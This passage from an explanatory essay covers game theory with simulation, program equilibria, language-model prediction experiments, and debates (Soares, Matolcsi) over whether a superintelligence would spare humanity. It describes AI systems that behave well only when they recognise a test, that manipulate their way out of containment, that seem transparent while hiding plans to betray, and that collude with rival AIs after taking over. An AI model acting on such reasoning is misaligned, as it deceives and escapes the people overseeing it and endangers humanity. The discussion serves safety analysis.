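Without simulation, the second player chooses left, which gives them a higher payoff than right whichever row the simulator picks. The simulator chooses down and gets 2, while the second player gets 1. Free simulation adds an equilibrium in which the second player chooses right, expecting the simulator to see this and respond with up. The simulator then gets 1 and the second player gets 2. The human who writes 9 gains in the same way from the agent's ability to predict. If somebody paid the simulator to simulate, the equilibrium in which it gets 2 would disappear. In Chicken, too, subsidised simulation removes the outcome in which the simulator drives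 straight and the other player swerves.

The simulated player can't gain from simulation in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In some other games, both players want simulation to be neither free nor too expensive. The outcome of such a game is unfair to the simulator if it never simulates and unfair to the other player if the simulator always does, and either can refuse to play. Kovařík and colleagues show that no simple test works for every game to determine whether simulation will be an improvement.

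### When the simulator learns only the odds

In all these games, the simulator learns the exact action, even if the other player chooses at random. A program could instead use a source of randomness that nobody can predict. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) examines games in which the simulator learns only how likely each action is. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, it might learn that a program plays each move a third of the time, which gives it no advantage.

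Their trust game has slightly different payoffs. Bob sends a robot to deal with Alice. If she trusts it and it cooperates, Alice and Bob each get 20. If she trusts it and it defects, she loses 100 and Bob gains 100. If she walks out, both get nothing. Simulating the robot costs Alice 2.

Suppose Bob's robot always cooperates. He could replace it with one that cooperates 99% of the time, and Alice would still trust it after simulating it. He can keep lowering the rate until the robot cooperates only five times in six. Trusting it is then worth 20 × 5/6 − 100 × 1/6 = 0 to Alice, while Bob's average payoff has risen from 20 to about 33. Alice has already spent the 2 on simulating by the time she learns the odds, so she has no reason to insist on better ones.

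But Alice can foresee this, so she won't pay 2 to simulate only to find a deal worth nothing. Without simulating, she walks out. Bob couldn't do this when Alice could learn the robot's exact action, because she would walk out each time it was about to defect.

The follow-up proves more generally that learning only the odds never produces an equilibrium that is better for both players if the simulated player sees the simulator's move before choosing its own. The theorem assumes that the simulated player never picks a response when another would be better for both. The simulated player can respond harshly to every move except the one it wants, and make even that move worth no more to the simulator than what it could get without the simulated player's help. The simulator then gains nothing from the deal and has no reason to pay for information. The trust game is one such case, because Bob's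 choice matters only if Alice has trusted him.

Some benefits remain in other games. Suppose Alice can also choose partial trust, which gives each player 10 if Bob's robot cooperates. If it defects, Alice loses 25 and Bob gains 25. The robot can't tell which kind of trust she has chosen. If it cooperates less than 15/17 of the time (about 88%), Alice will switch from full to partial trust after simulating. At that threshold, the switch would reduce Bob's expected payoff from about 29 to about 12, so he has a reason not to make the robot cooperate any less often. Full trust in a robot that cooperates 15/17 of the time is worth 5.9 to Alice, which is enough to cover the cost of simulating it.

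These payoffs have an equilibrium in which Bob uses the 88% robot 92% of the time and a robot that always defects the other 8%. Alice simulates about 31% of the time and otherwise gives partial trust. Her expected payoff is about 3.4 and his is about 17. The theorem behind this example requires that Bob value full trust enough that he would not accept less.

Learning the odds can also help when the players must agree on one of several ventures, each with its own trust problem. If they prefer different ventures, Bob may sometimes use a robot that pursues his favourite and sometimes one that pursues Alice's, and Alice can simulate the robot to learn which venture it pursues.

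The outcome of the password game improves when the simulator learns less. The second player can generate the password at random, so the simulator learns only that every password is equally likely. Kovařík and colleagues use this idea to construct games in which both players are better off if the simulator learns the probability of each action, but not if it learns the exact action.

### Why Drescher's problem is different

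Kovařík and colleagues point out that Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker resemble the trust game with simulation. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver is in Alice's position, since the driver must decide whether to trust the traveller and can foresee what the traveller will do. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor trusts the chooser by filling the opaque box, and the chooser cooperates by taking only that box.

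Simulation helps in the trust game because Alice, the player who needs reassurance, can simulate Bobble. In Drescher's problem, the chooser can simulate the predictor but the predictor can't simulate the chooser, so the player who can simulate is the one whose trustworthiness is in doubt. It is as if Bobble could simulate Alice while she could only reason about Bobble in general terms. She would still worry that Bobble will defect once she trusts it, and nothing Bobble learns about her makes that less likely.

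Suppose the strong agent had to pay to simulate the weak agent in the earlier trade, where each side could give up *c* so that the other gained *b*. Defecting is the strong agent's best response whatever the weak agent does, so it would never pay for a simulation, and both sides would defect. The positive theorem doesn't apply to this trade, because if the weak agent publicly committed to cooperating, the strong agent would still defect.

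These results suggest that the weak agent should be the one able to inspect the other. By assumption it can't run the strong agent's program to the end, but the strong agent might make itself easier to check, as Bobble does by sharing code. According to the 2024 follow-up, a player who wants to be trusted might help pay for the simulation. This has limits, because the other player would still be tempted to check less carefully and keep some of the money. Bobble also has little reason to make checking much cheaper than it needs to be. In the trust game it expects a payoff of 25 whether the programmer costs $7,000 or $1,000, and all the savings go to Alice.

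Bobble could also hand over fake code or change the code afterwards. Even if the code is genuine, the program might behave well only when it recognises a test. Duclaux and colleagues note that testing deters a player from cheating only if the player can't distinguish the tests from the real situation. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that AI systems may understand their circumstances well enough to respond strategically to such tests. Strong agents most need checking, but they may also be the hardest to check because they are more likely than weak ones to recognise a test.

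### Programs that run each other

Two programs that simulate each other in full may never finish. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) describes a program that avoids this, the ε-grounded FairBot. It cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent's program and copies the result.

When two of these programs meet, each simulation has a chance ε of stopping with "cooperate". Each program above it then copies that answer, until both original programs cooperate. If ε is 5%, about 20 programs run on average before the chain stops. Against a program that always defects, an ε-grounded FairBot cooperates only 5% of the time, so defecting gains very little.

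This method alone won't help a weak agent that can't run its partner's program. But Oesterheld shows that an ε-grounded FairBot can also cooperate with a FairBot that looks for proofs. A strong agent could therefore run the weak agent's program while the weak agent only proved something about the strong one, if the weak agent had enough computing power to find the proof.

The method is also harder to use in larger groups. With three players, each program would have to simulate the other two, each of which would simulate two more. If ε is small, the number of simulations may grow without limit.

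*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) relates programs of this kind to repeated games, with deeper levels of simulation corresponding to further rounds. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), all the players watch a simulation of their own interaction without knowing whether they are themselves in one. This set-up is equivalent to an infinitely repeated game in which later rounds count for less. The approach works for any number of players, but it can sustain outcomes worse than any equilibrium of the original game. According to the paper, players would probably use it only if each expected to gain.

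### Experiments with language models

Experiments with language models offer some evidence about how well one party can predict another just by reading its program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave twelve models the code of 239 programs that play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The prediction was one-sided because the programs had no information about the models.

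The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and replaced the class names. Its accuracy fell to 84% when they also scrambled every other name in the code. The models did significantly worse on programs that made random choices.

If a weak agent in the earlier trade were 88% accurate about both cooperators and defectors, the strong agent would have a reason to cooperate whenever the benefit was more than about 1.3 times the cost. But the experiment doesn't show that a weak agent could predict a strong partner this accurately. The programs came from a public library, and the models may have seen discussions of them in training. Nobody had designed them to fool a reader. The models also had to predict how a program treats an unconditional cooperator, which doesn't show how it would treat a partner that is trying to predict it.

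Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, tested a game in which a "dictator" has 60 units and can either share them equally with a recipient or take everything. The dictator reads the recipient's written strategy before deciding, and the recipient can do nothing to affect the outcome. Glass took nine short strategies and had the language model Claude Opus 4.6 decide what each would do as dictator when paired with each of the nine as recipient, including its own copy. Two other models judged the same 81 pairings and agreed with Claude's decisions in 79 and 78 of them.

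The highest-scoring strategy, Mirror, shares with exactly those recipients that would share with it. It scored 59.1, against 48.1 for always sharing and 40.4 for always taking. When Mirror meets itself, sharing and taking are both consistent with its rule, so the result depended on the model choosing to share. Glass calls this "a disposition of the arena, not a property of any strategy".

The scores also depend on every strategy playing both roles. In Glass's scoring, which values each extra unit less than the last, a recipient gains about five times as much from a share as the dictator loses by giving it. A strategy that shares as dictator therefore does well if this leads others to share with it when it is the recipient. Glass notes that the results would be the same for a single round with roles assigned at random.

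If a strategy always played the dictator, sharing would only lower its score, so always taking would score highest. An agent that chose its policy before learning its role could still have a reason to share. A strong agent that has always known it would be the dictator would first have to disregard that knowledge to have the same reason.

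## Humans bargaining with a superintelligence

Glass's dictator can read the recipient's strategy and has everything the recipient might want. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at almost every task, would be in a similar position if it took control of the world. It could predict what people would do, and they would have little left to offer it. Some people hope that it would leave humanity a few stars anyway, because UDT and related theories recommend cooperating in cases where causal decision theory recommends defecting. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares (2022) argues that this hope rests on a misunderstanding.

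### Why it need not cooperate

Soares begins with a variant of Newcomb's problem in which somebody decides whether to fill the opaque box without predicting what the agent will do. A UDT agent takes both boxes, because the contents don't depend on its choice.

Soares's main example is an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Humans have it locked in an isolated computer and offer to release it in return for half the universe. Soares expects that it would manipulate its way out, or that some organisation would release it because a competitor was close behind, but he sets both possibilities aside. Suppose the humans inspect the AI, don't fully understand it, and give it a 50% chance of keeping the bargain. Releasing it is then worth a quarter of the universe to them on average. That may be better than their prospects with the next AI somebody builds, so they release it.

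By the same reasoning, the humans would have released an AI that was going to betray them. Betraying them doesn't make release less likely and gets the AI twice as many paperclips. The humans are like the weak agent that only guesses, and no offer from such an agent is large enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

An AI that wanted a deal with humans would have a reason to make its mind easy to read. Soares argues that it would have an even stronger reason to seem easy to read while planning to defect. It might hide a password in a part of its mind that humans can't follow, and cooperate only with partners who understand it well enough to find the password. That would let it betray the humans and still trade with other superintelligences.

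*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives a simpler reason to expect betrayal: nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking its word. Accurate prediction can take the place of punishment, so the lack of punishment isn't decisive by itself, but the humans in Soares's example can't predict the AI accurately.

### What humans could do if they could check

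Soares thinks that people who could verify that an AI would keep a bargain would have little need to make one: "Those who can deal with devils, don't need to". To verify this, they would have to understand the AI's decisions in detail and confirm that it had correctly understood what they wanted. With that much knowledge, they could probably build an AI that helped them unconditionally.

Humans with this ability could also demand better terms. They could keep the AI switched off unless it designed a successor that would verifiably use 99.9% of the universe for human purposes and 0.1% for paperclips. If it refused, they could try a different AI. One commenter on Soares's post objected that all the AIs the humans might create could follow the same policy of refusing anything less than half. Each AI would sometimes lose its chance of release, but would do better on average if the humans gave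 in.

Competition between AI developers weakens the humans' position further. The same commenter imagined an AI that wants paperclips and a rival laboratory that will soon release, without conditions, a second AI that wants staples. The humans insist on half the universe. The first AI could refuse, on the understanding that the second will make three-quarters of the universe into paperclips and the rest into staples. The first then gets three-quarters instead of half, the second gets a quarter instead of nothing, and the humans get nothing. The two AIs could reach this deal acausally before the humans knew they had a competitor.

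### Smaller requests

Another commenter accepted the argument about half the universe but thought it failed for much smaller shares, between a millionth and a trillionth. A small request requires much less accuracy. If release is worth the whole universe to the AI, then under the accuracy condition from the earlier trade, conceding a share *c* is worthwhile when 2*q* − 1 > *c*. For a single star system, which Soares puts at about 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe, human accuracy would only have to be very slightly better than chance.

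Soares replies that a superintelligence could establish that the humans were less accurate than that. Ruling out a possibility at odds of 10²⁴ to 1 takes about as much evidence as 80 coin tosses provide, and the AI could study the humans after its release and see that they had looked in the wrong place. Soares argues that what matters is whether the humans would have treated *this* AI differently if it had been going to keep its side of the bargain, even though people might be better than chance at telling friendly AIs from hostile ones.

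Soares's argument avoids the mistake that Drescher attributed to the strong agent, because Soares's AI finds out that the humans' decision never depended on its choice. It is much less clear that the AI could be as certain of this as Soares claims, since it would have to be almost perfectly sure of its model of how people think.

An AI might also spare humans to satisfy other trading partners. Soares accepts that a UDT agent would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator if, for instance, 90% of the agents it expected to meet would punish it for not cooperating. He doubts that many such agents exist, or that they could offer the AI as much as it would gain by taking the humans' share.

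In a later exchange under the post, Dai suggested that Yudkowsky was partly responsible for the hope that Soares criticises. About fifteen years earlier, Yudkowsky had argued that smart players would cooperate with less capable ones, which seemed to Dai to imply that humans could cooperate with an unaligned AI (one that does not share human goals). Yudkowsky answered that he had meant less capable players who could still simulate the smarter ones faithfully in most respects, and that he hadn't realised they were talking about humans. Dai pointed to an old comment in which Yudkowsky had used Dai himself as the weaker player. In both positions, cooperation now depends on what the weaker side can predict.

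One commenter hoped that under a fully developed UDT, an agent would choose its policy as if it didn't yet know which agent it was. A superintelligence would then take into account that it might have been one of the humans. Another commenter replied that an agent following functional decision theory can still care only about its own goals, and saw no reason to expect an AI to adopt the more generous theory before it took over.

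### Payment from the futures that humans control

The other main proposal relies on the possibility that humans may keep control in some futures and lose it in others. Humans who keep control could use some of their resources to reward the kinds of AI that would have spared humanity if those AIs had taken control. This doesn't require today's humans to know what an AI is thinking.

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, traces the idea to Rolf Nelson, who proposed it in 2007 on the SL4 message board as a way to deter a hostile AI. The idea later appeared briefly in the book *Superintelligence* as "anthropic capture". Both these early versions and the main version of Matolcsi's proposal rely on the AI's doubt about whether it is in a simulation.

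In that version, humans who have built a superintelligence that shares their goals simulate many societies on the verge of creating advanced AI. They give ten real planets to any AI that takes over its simulated society, stops other dangerous AIs from appearing and binds itself to leave people free on Earth for at least a billion years. An AI that refuses gets no planets but isn't punished, so Matolcsi does not regard the offer as a threat. A young AI in the real world can't tell whether it is in a simulation, so it has a reason to give up one planet for the chance of ten. It has to bind itself before it becomes intelligent enough to find out.

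Soares objected that the number of simulations makes no difference to an AI that cares about total paperclips. Suppose humans prevail in only a billionth of futures but run a trillion simulations there. The AI may think it is 1,000 times more likely to be in a simulation than not, but the humans control only a billionth of the resources. Matolcsi largely agreed, but thought that the first AI to take over might not reason this way, and that simulations would use few resources compared with those handed over in the trade.

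Without the simulations, this is an acausal trade. The humans who prevail predict what each AI would have done, and reward only those that would have spared people. They are no longer weak predictors, because they have their own superintelligence to help them. The AI may now be the weaker predictor, since it has to decide soon after taking over whether to spare people, and it may not yet be able to work out what humans in another future would do.

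### How much an AI would concede

In a hypothetical example, humans prevail in 5% of futures and offer 1% of their resources to an AI that would have conceded resources to them if it had won. The AI prevails in the other 95% and concedes a share *x* of its resources. The humans predict with accuracy *q* whether the AI would concede.

By conceding, the AI gives up 0.95*x* on average and receives 0.05 × 0.01 × *q*. If it refuses, it gives up nothing and receives 0.05 × 0.01 × (1 − *q*) from humans who misjudge it. Conceding is better when

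0.95*x* < 0.0005 × (2*q* − 1).

If the humans predict perfectly, the AI gains by conceding anything up to about 0.05% of its resources (0.0005/0.95). If they are only 60% accurate, the limit drops to about 0.01%. The table shows the limit for other chances of success, with the offer still at 1%.

| Share of futures in which humans prevail | Perfect prediction | 75% accuracy | 60% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
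| 20% | 0.25% | 0.125% | 0.05% |
| 5% | 0.053% | 0.026% | 0.011% |
| 1% | 0.010% | 0.005% | 0.002% |
| 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.0005% | 0.0002% |

These figures assume that the AI values resources linearly, so that twice as many are twice as good. They also assume that each side would control the same amount of resources if it won, that the humans predict AIs that concede as accurately as AIs that refuse, and that nobody else makes an offer. Most importantly, they assume that the AI cares about futures in which it lost and gives them their original weight. An AI that cared only about the future it was in, and was sure that it wasn't being simulated, would concede nothing.

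Even the smaller limits may be enough to preserve Earth. The AI's main loss from doing so might be a delay in expanding into space, because distant galaxies are always moving permanently out of reach. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that each year of delay loses about one five-billionth of the reachable universe. Matolcsi raises this to at most one part in a hundred million to allow for alien civilisations that might claim territory first. At 60% accuracy, an offer of about one part in a million would make up for a year's delay at the higher estimate.

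In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Soares accepted the basic arithmetic. If humans survive in one future out of *X* and offer one part in *Y* of their resources, they are offering the AI something of value as long as 1/(*XY*) of a universe is more than the resources needed to preserve them. Here *X* is 20 and *Y* is 100, so the offer is worth 1/2,000 of a universe, or 0.05%.

But the trade can't increase the total resources that humans expect to control. They give up 1% of the universe in 5% of futures, an average of 0.05%. In return, the AI will concede at most 0.053% in 95% of futures, which also averages 0.05%. If prediction is imperfect, humans get back less than they give up. Soares had made this objection in the comments on his own post, saying that humans who prevailed could just use the resources themselves.

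The trade therefore makes sense only for people who value the first small share of a universe more than the last, as many seem to. One commenter would choose certain survival for 100 million people, including loved ones, over a gamble with a 99% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of a future, however large. Matolcsi concedes that the trade is bad for a total utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible across all futures, but he also wants his friends and their children to live.

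### What the five per cent measures

Soares's more serious objection is that somebody who gives humanity a 20% chance of success may only be unsure how hard it is to align an AI. Humans may succeed in nearly every future if the problem is easy and in almost none if it is hard, so there may be hardly any successful humans to trade with the AI.

To illustrate how bad humanity's odds could be, Soares supposes that it could win only through 75 separate coincidences, each with the probability of a coin landing heads. The survivors could then trade away everything they had and still struggle to get even one star for everybody else. Matolcsi and another participant, Ryan, thought this far too pessimistic. They argued that chance events decades ago affected who was born, and that if one person's work can reduce the risk by even one part in ten billion, chance must affect the outcome much more than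 Soares's figure allows.

Soares agreed that the odds improve as one looks further back, and he did not offer the figure as an estimate. But survivors whose history separated from ours long ago, though they may be more numerous, would also have many more lost populations to rescue. The survivors who would care about us most are those whose history separated from ours recently, and there may be very few of them.

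The difficulty of aligning an AI is partly a logical fact, so the strong agent's original problem arises in this dispute too. A superintelligence may work out that humans were never going to succeed, treat this as settled and refuse the trade. If it had chosen its policy before working this out, it might have agreed. One of Matolcsi's commenters similarly noted that an AI would need to gather evidence to be sure that humans had no chance, and might have to commit itself before gathering it.

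Ryan proposed an insurance agreement among civilisations that don't yet know how competent they are. In his example, three planets each have an independent 50% chance of losing control to an AI. Any that succeed commit up to a thousandth of their resources to saving the people on the others. Everyone survives unless all three planets fail, so each planet's chance of destruction falls from 50% to 12.5%.

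Soares compared humanity to a lifelong smoker with a visible tumour who wants to join an insurance pool, because civilisations that think a little longer will discover they are more competent than we are and decline to insure us. Ryan answered that this is counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi in place of the coin, where UDT is supposed to pay even though the agent could look up the digit. Soares replied that the agreement resembles a contract that becomes void if anyone reads the fine print, and that competent civilisations would rightly be suspicious of it.

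Ryan is right that the two cases have the same structure. Under Demski's policy selection, however, a civilisation that needs only a little thought to judge its own competence will do so before it chooses a policy, and won't join the pool. The pool also protects its members less if they tend to fail for the same reasons. If the three planets always succeeded or failed together, the pool would leave the chance of destruction at 50%.

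### Whether humans would pay

Under the proposal, humans also face the strong agent's temptation to renege. If they win and know it, giving planets to an AI that lost gains them nothing. Matolcsi worries that once he is safe, he will decide that ten planets are too much to give up for people in another future. He wants to commit himself now to handing them over.

One commenter doubted that anything people do today could bind them in this way, since a child might promise to spend all their adult wealth on comic books but would ignore the promise as an adult. Matolcsi replied that an adult might well honour a promise to spend one hundred-millionth of that wealth on action figures. The commenter thought this comparison understated the sacrifice, because people today soon run out of good uses for extra money, whereas future utilitarians might not run out of uses for extra planets.

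Others warned against making the promise at all. Committing to such trades before understanding them may make someone a target for blackmail, and a rush to commit could start a commitment race. Matolcsi then weakened his promise. If humanity wins and he lives to see it, he will support the scheme and spend a significant part of his own resources on it if necessary, unless a serious new objection arises.

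Since an AI can't be sure what humans will do, it should discount the offer, though not to zero. The largest worthwhile concession was about 0.053% in the example with perfect prediction. It falls to about 0.026% if there is a 50% chance that the humans keep their side of the deal, and to about 0.005% if there is a 10% chance.

Not everybody has to take part in the trade. If eight billion people divided the universe equally, 80 of them would own one part in a hundred million, Matolcsi's upper estimate for the share lost to a year's delay. The trade would require more than this if humans prevailed in less than half of futures, but even twenty times as much would take only 1,600 people. This depends on individuals being free to use their shares as they like. If a single authority controlled everything and saw no value in the trade, a minority who wanted to make it couldn't.

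### Whether others could outbid them

Other parties might offer the AI something in return for using Earth differently. Soares asks why anyone powerful enough to influence a superintelligence would care about humans in particular rather than, say, giant gold obelisks. Unaligned AIs in different futures could also trade with each other. One might offer to turn its last two planets into paperclips if another turned its last planet into staples, and the other AI could prefer that to the humans' offer.

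Matolcsi thinks it would be hard to offer more for Earth than humans would, because few others have a special attachment to it. Humans would give up ten planets for Earth, while an AI that values all planets equally would never give up more than one. But an AI that can easily get paperclips in its own future might offer better terms than humans can. Matolcsi's argument works best if humans are unusually willing to give up far more for Earth than its resources are worth.

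The humans also have to offer something the AI wants, and unaligned AIs might have very different goals from one another. Soares thought this would make the trade impractical, because survivors couldn't tell which AI had destroyed a given population. Matolcsi replied that they could pick a goal at random, weighting each goal by how often AIs with that goal arise. If there are 100 equally common goals, the paperclip AI wins in 0.95% of futures and receives what the humans offer in 0.05%. Both figures are a hundredth of what they were before, so the largest concession worth making for the AI stays the same.

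Soares first answered that survivors couldn't sample accurately enough from the AIs that actually arise. He withdrew this objection after a private discussion in which he and Matolcsi tried to agree on terms for a bet. He still thought that if anybody saved humans, it would more likely be aliens buying copies of their minds than people keeping a bargain. The aliens might treat the copies well, but they might also want them for purposes no human would have chosen.

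Even a successful trade might come too late to save many people. Matolcsi would reduce the number of planets the AI receives in proportion to how many people it killed while taking over. But an AI racing against rivals stands to gain the whole reachable universe by winning, so losing a few planets would hardly deter it from using weapons of mass destruction if doing so improved its chances.
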